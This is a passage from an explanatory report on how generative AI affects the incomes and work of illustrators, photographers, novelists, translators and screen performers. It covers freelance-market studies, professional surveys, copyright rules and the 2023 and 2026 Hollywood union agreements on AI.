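This matters more in creative work than the number of jobs suggests, because beginners often learn the trade on routine commissions. In an essay for *The New York Times*, Petre and Ticona describe how the artist Karla Ortiz supported herself early in her career by colouring comics and making art for video games. She said she could not have lived as an artist without those jobs, and she thinks many people can no longer find them because employers use AI. If she is right, some of the loss will appear only in ten or twenty years, as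 a shortage of experienced illustrators.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Who or what it covers | Period | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts on a global freelance site | July 2021–July 2023 | Number of posts | Writing and coding down 21%, images down 17%, relative to manual jobs |
| Hui and colleagues | About 80,000 Upwork freelancers | Jan 2022–April 2023 | Jobs and earnings | Writers and designers: jobs down 2%, earnings down 5% |
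| Teutloff and colleagues | Over 3 million freelance posts | Jan 2021–Sept 2023 | Number of posts | Replaceable skills down 25% relative to unaffected ones |
| Siddiq and Zhang | 49,610 Upwork freelancers | Jan 2021–March 2026 | Contracts won | Most exposed down 7%, and 9.6% in the last year |
| Makridis | American artistic occupations | 2017–2024 | Earnings, jobs, hours | No general fall in earnings, mixed employment, longer hours |
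| Otis College | California's creative industries | Late 2022–2025 | Jobs | Down 14%, but up in the most exposed occupations |
| Politano | American creative industries | 2022–2026 | Jobs | Down by more than 200,000 |
| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | Americans aged 22–25 and 30–49 | 2018–Sept 2026 | Employment | Young people in exposed jobs fell behind, imprecisely |

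The freelance results and Makridis's can both be true. If a typical writer gets a tenth of her income from freelance sites, and that income falls by 30%, her total earnings fall by 3%. That would be hard to distinguish from chance in a national survey. But freelancers who get all their income from those sites would lose 30% of it.

Siddiq and Zhang's is the only freelance study in the table that runs past 2023, and its estimates grow over time. No study of artists' earnings yet covers 2025 or 2026.

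### Photography, recorded music and artists' incomes

Makridis writes for Gallup that photography reduced demand for painted portraits and recording raised fears for live music, but that in each case "the arts adapted rather than disappeared". W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) adds his example of MP3 files, which hurt CD sales before musicians adapted through concerts and streaming. This is true of the arts, but less true of the people who were earning a living from them when the technology arrived.

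In the 1830s, people who wanted a small portrait went to a painter of miniatures. According to the historian Gisèle Freund, Marseille had only four or five miniaturists around 1850, each painting perhaps 50 portraits a year and earning barely enough to support their families. A few years later the city had dozens of photographers, most of whom earned far more. So photography created more work than it destroyed, because portraits became cheap enough for many more people to buy. Some miniaturists became photographers, but their old trade almost vanished.

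Cinema musicians fared worse. In the 1920s, cinemas employed them to accompany silent films. Then films with recorded sound arrived, and by 1930 a reported 22,000 cinema musicians in the United States had lost their jobs. Concerts survived, as Makridis says, but they did not have enough vacancies for all these musicians.

File-sharing and streaming have also hurt musicians by lowering the price of music. According to Politano, the threat of piracy pushed prices down until services such as Spotify could offer nearly all music for about the price of one album a month. He says the industry has never recovered its CD-era income, even before adjusting for inflation. The American record industry's own figures, however, show that sales passed their 1999 level in 2021 before inflation, though they are still far lower after adjusting for it.

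Musicians turned to touring and used recordings to advertise concerts. That worked best for the few stars who, by Krueger's figures, take most of the concert revenue.

Generative AI may also differ from these technologies in ways that make adapting harder. A family that wanted a photograph in 1855 had to hire a photographer, so photography created a new trade, but a café owner who wants a poster can now make one herself with an image generator. Musicians who lost record sales could still earn money from concerts, while most illustrators and copywriters have no equivalent. Some sell prints at fairs or teach workshops, but usually to supplement their commissions, which clients may now be cutting.

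## Commissions, fees and contracts

Freelance marketplaces record how many jobs clients post, but not how the remaining jobs have changed. When professional bodies and researchers asked creative workers, many said their commissions had become stranger and paid less. How a worker fares depends on her skill, but also on how she charges, whether her client needs to own the copyright, and whether a union bargains for her.

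### What illustrators report

In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, published a survey of 549 illustrators, 46% of whom said they had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32% in 2025. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of a report in the trade magazine *The Bookseller*, also gives figures on changes in commissions.

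| What illustrators had experienced | Share |
|---|---|
| AI images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| A request to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| A request for a shorter deadline | 27% |

More than half of respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists had also lost work to AI, and that clients had hired some of them to redraw or refine AI art.

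A client who sends an illustrator a generated picture has already decided on the composition. Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism helps an illustrator who develops the concept and leaves the rendering to AI, but not one whose client supplies the concept and hires her to render it. Lamia Siddiqua, a designer interviewed in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, said that clients often brief her with an AI-generated idea, which she has to rework "in our own way".

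The 46% figure is probably too high for illustrators as a whole. In its survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in commissions before asking any questions, and said it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. Illustrators who had lost work had more reason to respond. If they were three times as likely to respond as other illustrators, the true share would be about 22%.

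Respondents also have to guess why a client disappeared. Some clients say they used AI, but others stop writing, perhaps because they have no money. The association reports that a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets have also hurt illustrators. Respondents can miss losses too, since an illustrator may never hear from a café owner who used AI instead of hiring her.

The rise from 32% is more informative, because the same biases should affect both years. But the question seems to be whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI, so the share would grow even if clients were dropping them at a steady rate. The mix of respondents may also have changed. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the rest. A change in the mix can't explain the whole rise, though, because at 2026 rates even a sample with nobody from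 a marginalised group would have given 36%.

Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the past year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. For comparison, the median self-employed income of British visual artists is £12,500.

### Photographers, novelists and artists who refuse AI

A survey by the Association of Photographers, another British body, got about 600 replies from 3,000 members in January 2026. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, members reported licensing 65% fewer commissioned images than a year before. The share who had lost work to AI, 58%, had not changed since 2025, but the average reported loss had more than doubled, according to PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*.

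That average of £34,900 a person seems to come from only a small minority who put a figure on their losses, and they may have been the ones who lost most. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", which must mean £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29 people, although 58% of 600 is about 350. Respondents' incomes had also risen by 10% over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in commissions unless the remaining work paid much better or a different set of members replied.

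Novelists mostly report losing work other than their novels. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists and 74 agents and publishing professionals, conducted between February and May 2025. Of the novelists, 39% said AI had already reduced their income and 85% expected it to do so in future. Collett says most authors rely on sidelines such as copywriting and translation, which she describes as "rapidly drying up". Readers' loyalty to a novelist does little to protect that side income.

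Just over half of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. That is a forecast by worried people, but the respondents distinguished between genres. Two-thirds of everyone surveyed considered romance authors "extremely threatened", a larger share than for thriller or crime writers. Romance is also one of the genres where AI books have multiplied fastest on Amazon.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) screened respondents more carefully for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, a survey of 378 visual artists conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at a professional convention or through artists they trusted, and asked the others for evidence such as a portfolio. Three-quarters of the respondents made their living mainly from art. More than half (54%) said AI had reduced their income, 75% said it had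 made their work less secure, and a third said clients or employers now expected work sooner.

Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but doesn't make a sample representative. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, advertised the survey through his own social networks, and 99% of the respondents disliked generative AI. Only 15% ever used it in their work. Foley's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of creatives used AI, especially those who could "afford to take the risk". Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) found that most of nearly 2,000 creatives were neither enthusiasts nor opponents, but Adobe sells AI tools, so it also has an interest in the answer. Surveys like these are good evidence of what their respondents think, but much weaker evidence of what proportion of all artists hold a given view.

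The artists' comments on their clients may be more useful than the percentages. Respondents whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with customers, while those whose bosses encouraged it tended to be employees. One illustrator said publishers forbade AI but advertisers used it more and more. Another said art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it. Artists who sell at conventions said their customers avoid AI, and one had gained customers as a result. aicentral similarly reports in *The Market for Imperfection* that some illustrators and agencies did well in 2025. Buyers who avoid AI, like those P3 describes, seem to be common in publishing and at conventions.

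They also make new demands. One respondent now records the making of most pieces for fear of a false accusation. The client gets this proof without paying for the extra work.

### The adoption bind

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* uses the term "adoption bind" for the position of its 13 Bangladeshi freelancers who use AI and also say it is replacing freelance work. Each freelancer uses AI to avoid falling behind, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls for everyone.

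Suppose ten designers each sell four logos a week at £50 and earn £200. One starts using AI, works twice as fast, cuts her price to £40 and sells eight, earning £320. The others have to follow. Once all ten use AI, competition pushes the price down to £25, and if clients still want 40 logos a week, each designer earns £100. A designer who then gave up AI would be worse off, because she would spend twice as long on each £25 logo. The designers would get back to £200 only if cheaper logos made clients order twice as many.

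Interview participants described something similar. Sajjad Hossain said his community of freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now do it for one, two or three. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then template sites and AI. Israt Jahan, who does marketing work, said clients who offer her less say they could do the job with AI. Clients can offer less for this reason even if they are wrong about what AI can do or have never tried it.

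Of the 16 freelancers who said AI was replacing work, 11 thought it was replacing other people's, such as that of beginners or people in another trade. They could be right, since skilled users may well keep their clients. But these are freelancers' views of their market, and the study did not measure AI's effect on it. Only three of the 30 freelancers directly described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they could charge.

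Agencies also face the question of who benefits from the time AI saves. D&AD (2026), a British organisation that gives awards for design and advertising, reports that AI has made work faster but 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge, and that clients have received the gain. Clients would gain only if agencies bill for time, since an agency paid by the project keeps the saving. D&AD says the most successful agencies are starting to charge for decisions and intellectual property instead of delivery. According to D&AD's *AI Learning* page, the report draws on 197 conversations with creative leaders in 30 countries, so it largely leaves out the views of junior staff.

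### Correcting AI drafts, and learning the trade

Clients who generate their own drafts with AI still hire people to fix them. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that this work pays less than original work and gradually destroys the worker's skills. A copywriter who spends her days removing a model's mistakes gets little practice at writing. Clients also assume that almost anyone can make the corrections, although fluent text can contain errors that only an expert would catch.

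Since before generative AI, agencies have paid translators lower rates to correct machine translations. A translator who earns 8p a word and translates 2,500 words a day makes £200. At 4p a word, she has to correct 5,000 words a day to make the same, and if the machine's prose is smooth but wrong, correcting it can take as long as translating from scratch. As machines improve, their translations need less correction, and Rajpal expects AI agents to take over the correcting as well.

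He wrote a position paper, based partly on interviews he has not finished analysing. He also assumes that correcting work teaches little, though that depends on the job. Editors learn a lot about prose by fixing other people's, but they have usually written some of their own first, and they have time to think about what is wrong.

Freelancers can learn new skills instead, and AI can help teach them. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20. Many used chatbots to plan their learning but didn't trust them as a main teacher, because they had to check so many of their answers. They were learning what would sell now, at the expense of long-term development, and were wary of sharing tips with people bidding for the same jobs. They also had no credible way to show clients what they had learned. Only five of the 71 did design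 or creative work and 16 wrote or made content, so most were not artists. But the difficulty of proving new skills to clients would affect artists too, particularly if Siddiq and Zhang are right that credentials and reputation now count for less with clients.

Beginners are worse off, because they learned through routine work. D&AD says the entry-level jobs that trained future creative leaders are disappearing, and suggests rebuilding junior roles around critique and cultural awareness. This might not work. A junior designer may learn to tell a good layout from a bad one by making many bad ones, so a company that hires her to criticise AI layouts would be paying for judgement she hasn't yet developed.

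Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AI will replace the "median human" in most fields but not the best people. Petre and Ticona reply in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.* that a median writer in her twenties may become a great one in her forties if she can afford to keep writing. Every client who saves £200 by generating a picture is also declining to pay for part of somebody's training, and no single client has a reason to take that into account.

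### Copyright in AI output

Some clients in Jiang and colleagues' survey discouraged AI because of copyright. In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author creates. In March 2025 an appeals court upheld this rule against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In January the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone give users too little control over a picture to make them its author. It does protect what a person adds, such as substantial changes or the way they select and arrange generated material. In 2023, for example, it let Kristina Kashtanova keep the copyright in the text and layout of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not in the individual pictures, which Midjourney had generated.

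Suppose a publisher generates a cartoon fox for a picture book. An American rival could print the same fox on lunchboxes without paying for a licence. If exclusive rights to the fox are worth £50,000, the publisher has good reason to pay an illustrator £5,000 to draw it, even if no reader could tell the difference. So copyright can sustain demand for human work where P3 fails, because the publisher is paying for ownership.

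Copyright's human authorship requirement protects some jobs better than others. A café gains almost nothing from owning the copyright in a poster, and a company can defend its logo under trade mark law whoever designed it. A publisher needs only enough human authorship to own the parts that matter, so one illustrator who substantially reworks generated pages might replace three who would have drawn them. Closely copying an AI picture by hand would add little that the law protects, so some clients who commission redrawn images may own less than they think.

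The novelist Tracy Chevalier told Cambridge that publishers would almost inevitably choose AI novels if these were cheaper, and she counted keeping the copyright among the savings. In the United States, however, a publisher would own no copyright in wholly generated prose, so anyone could sell the same book. A novel that a person has heavily rewritten is a safer investment, which favours AI-assisted work over AI-generated work. The publisher could also conceal how the book was made, because applicants for registration have to declare AI material but the Copyright Office has no reliable way to check.

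The rule also varies by country. Since 1988, British law has given copyright in computer-generated works without a human author to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion. If more courts took that view, studios and publishers would lose one of their main reasons to insist on human authors.

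### The Hollywood agreements

Studios usually employ American screenwriters and own the copyright in their scripts, but as employees the writers can bargain collectively. Most novelists and freelance illustrators start out owning their work, but American competition law can treat them as separate businesses and forbid them to agree on minimum fees. Only 12% of the artists who answered Jiang and colleagues' question about unions belonged to one.

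The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms in September 2023, after a 148-day strike, according to DLA Piper (2023). Most importantly, studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay, credit or rights. Studios normally pay less for a rewrite than for a complete script, so without this term a studio could have generated a first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under the agreement, a writer who turns a generated draft into a screenplay gets the fee for a screenplay. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI material, and can't make them use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

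These terms forbid the discount that Rajpal describes for copywriters and translators. Screenwriters have this protection mainly because they could stop work together, which copywriters on Upwork can't do. Talent and lived experience have little to do with the difference.

The guild's members ratified a new agreement in April 2026 with 90% in favour, and it runs until May 2030 (WGA (2026)). The agreement keeps the 2023 terms and protects what a writer earns from a script, but it can't make studios commission scripts. According to the WGA's own summary, a key aim of the negotiations was to rescue the health fund, which was struggling partly because there were fewer jobs.

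The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023. The AI terms in that year's agreement dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real actor's voice or likeness, and required studios to get consent for many uses of them. Members approved a stronger agreement in 2026, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The table is based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

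| Use of AI | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Replica the studio did not make itself | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same protections as a scanned replica |
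| Replica used during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Wholly synthetic performer | Notice to the union, then bargaining | Also has to bring "significant additional value" |

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real actor but isn't recognisable as any particular person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, presented by a production company as an AI actress in 2025. Studios now commit to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to cast a synthetic in a human role unless it adds significant value to the film and also adds value compared with a digital replica. A replica needs a real actor, who has to consent and gets paid. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says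 replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things, so synthetics will rarely meet these conditions.

If a studio breaks these rules, the union can take it to arbitration and claim more than an actor would have earned in the role. Without that provision, a studio that saved $20,000 by using a synthetic would risk at most having to pay that money back. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes this as the union's way of discouraging synthetics after it accepted a deal that leaves studios free to use them. But the agreement does not define "significant additional value", and a studio might argue that a synthetic makes an otherwise unaffordable scene possible. It also does not bind companies that have not signed it, including those that generate whole videos for social media.

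Other workers may find it harder to win such terms. Sam Wheeler, who runs the eastern branch of the WGA, told Petre and Ticona that media companies resist AI clauses as stubbornly as they resist spending on health care, even when they have no plans to use AI.

### Consent and payment for training

Models learned to write and draw from the work of people whom clients now pay less. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that five British creators' organisations, including the illustrators' and photographers' associations, have called for a legal framework covering consent, licensing, ethical training data, accountability and pay. In the illustrators' survey, 98% said AI companies should get permission before training on copyrighted pictures. Creators argue that a company that took their work without asking now sells a product that competes with them.

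AI developers answer that a model learns patterns from works and does not republish them, and that copyright has never covered style or general knowledge. They also say nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of texts and pictures, and that a licensing requirement would leave the field to the few companies that could afford it. Creators can reply that record labels have already licensed large catalogues, although musicians have not necessarily benefited.

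American judges have disagreed about the competition argument. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, meaning it needed no permission. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competing books. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The same week, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in very little time. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had offered no real evidence that its model had hurt their sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues have since collected sales data on genre fiction that come closer to the evidence he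 wanted, although they don't isolate the effect of any one company's model.

Governments have to choose whether to bar AI training on a work unless its owner agrees (opt-in) or allow it unless the owner objects (opt-out). The European Union has had an opt-out rule for commercial data mining since 2019, and Britain's government proposed one in late 2024. In the Cambridge survey, 93% of novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out, and 86% of all respondents preferred opt-in. Both systems would produce the same result if every creator acted on their wishes. But an opt-out rule also lets developers train on work by people who never hear about the choice, and on pictures that circulate on sites the illustrators don't control, where they can't attach an objection.

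Requiring consent would probably raise creators' incomes less than many hope. If an image company paid £100 million a year for two billion pictures, each would earn 5p, and an illustrator with 500 pictures would get £25 a year. She couldn't hold out for more, because the model would be just as good without her pictures. Creators would have to refuse together, and about half of the novelists want a writers' union or society to negotiate for them. However, 89.9% of photographers in their association's survey said they had no interest in licensing pictures for machine learning.

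The Hollywood unions won only a modest concession on AI training. Under both 2026 agreements, studios must notify the union if they license members' work to train certain commercial AI systems, and must discuss the licence, including any payment, if the union asks, but neither agreement guarantees anyone a share of the licensing income. The actors' agreement limits this duty to licences that a studio sells to an unaffiliated company for a public product, so a studio that trains its own private model on its films doesn't have to notify the union under this clause.

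Permission is worth much more when a developer wants one particular person's work. To make a model imitate an author, Chakrabarty and colleagues had to fine-tune it on her books. If the law required her consent, she could refuse or name a price, and the developer would have no substitute. But she would still compete with general models for work that doesn't need to sound like her, including the copywriting and translation that many novelists live on.
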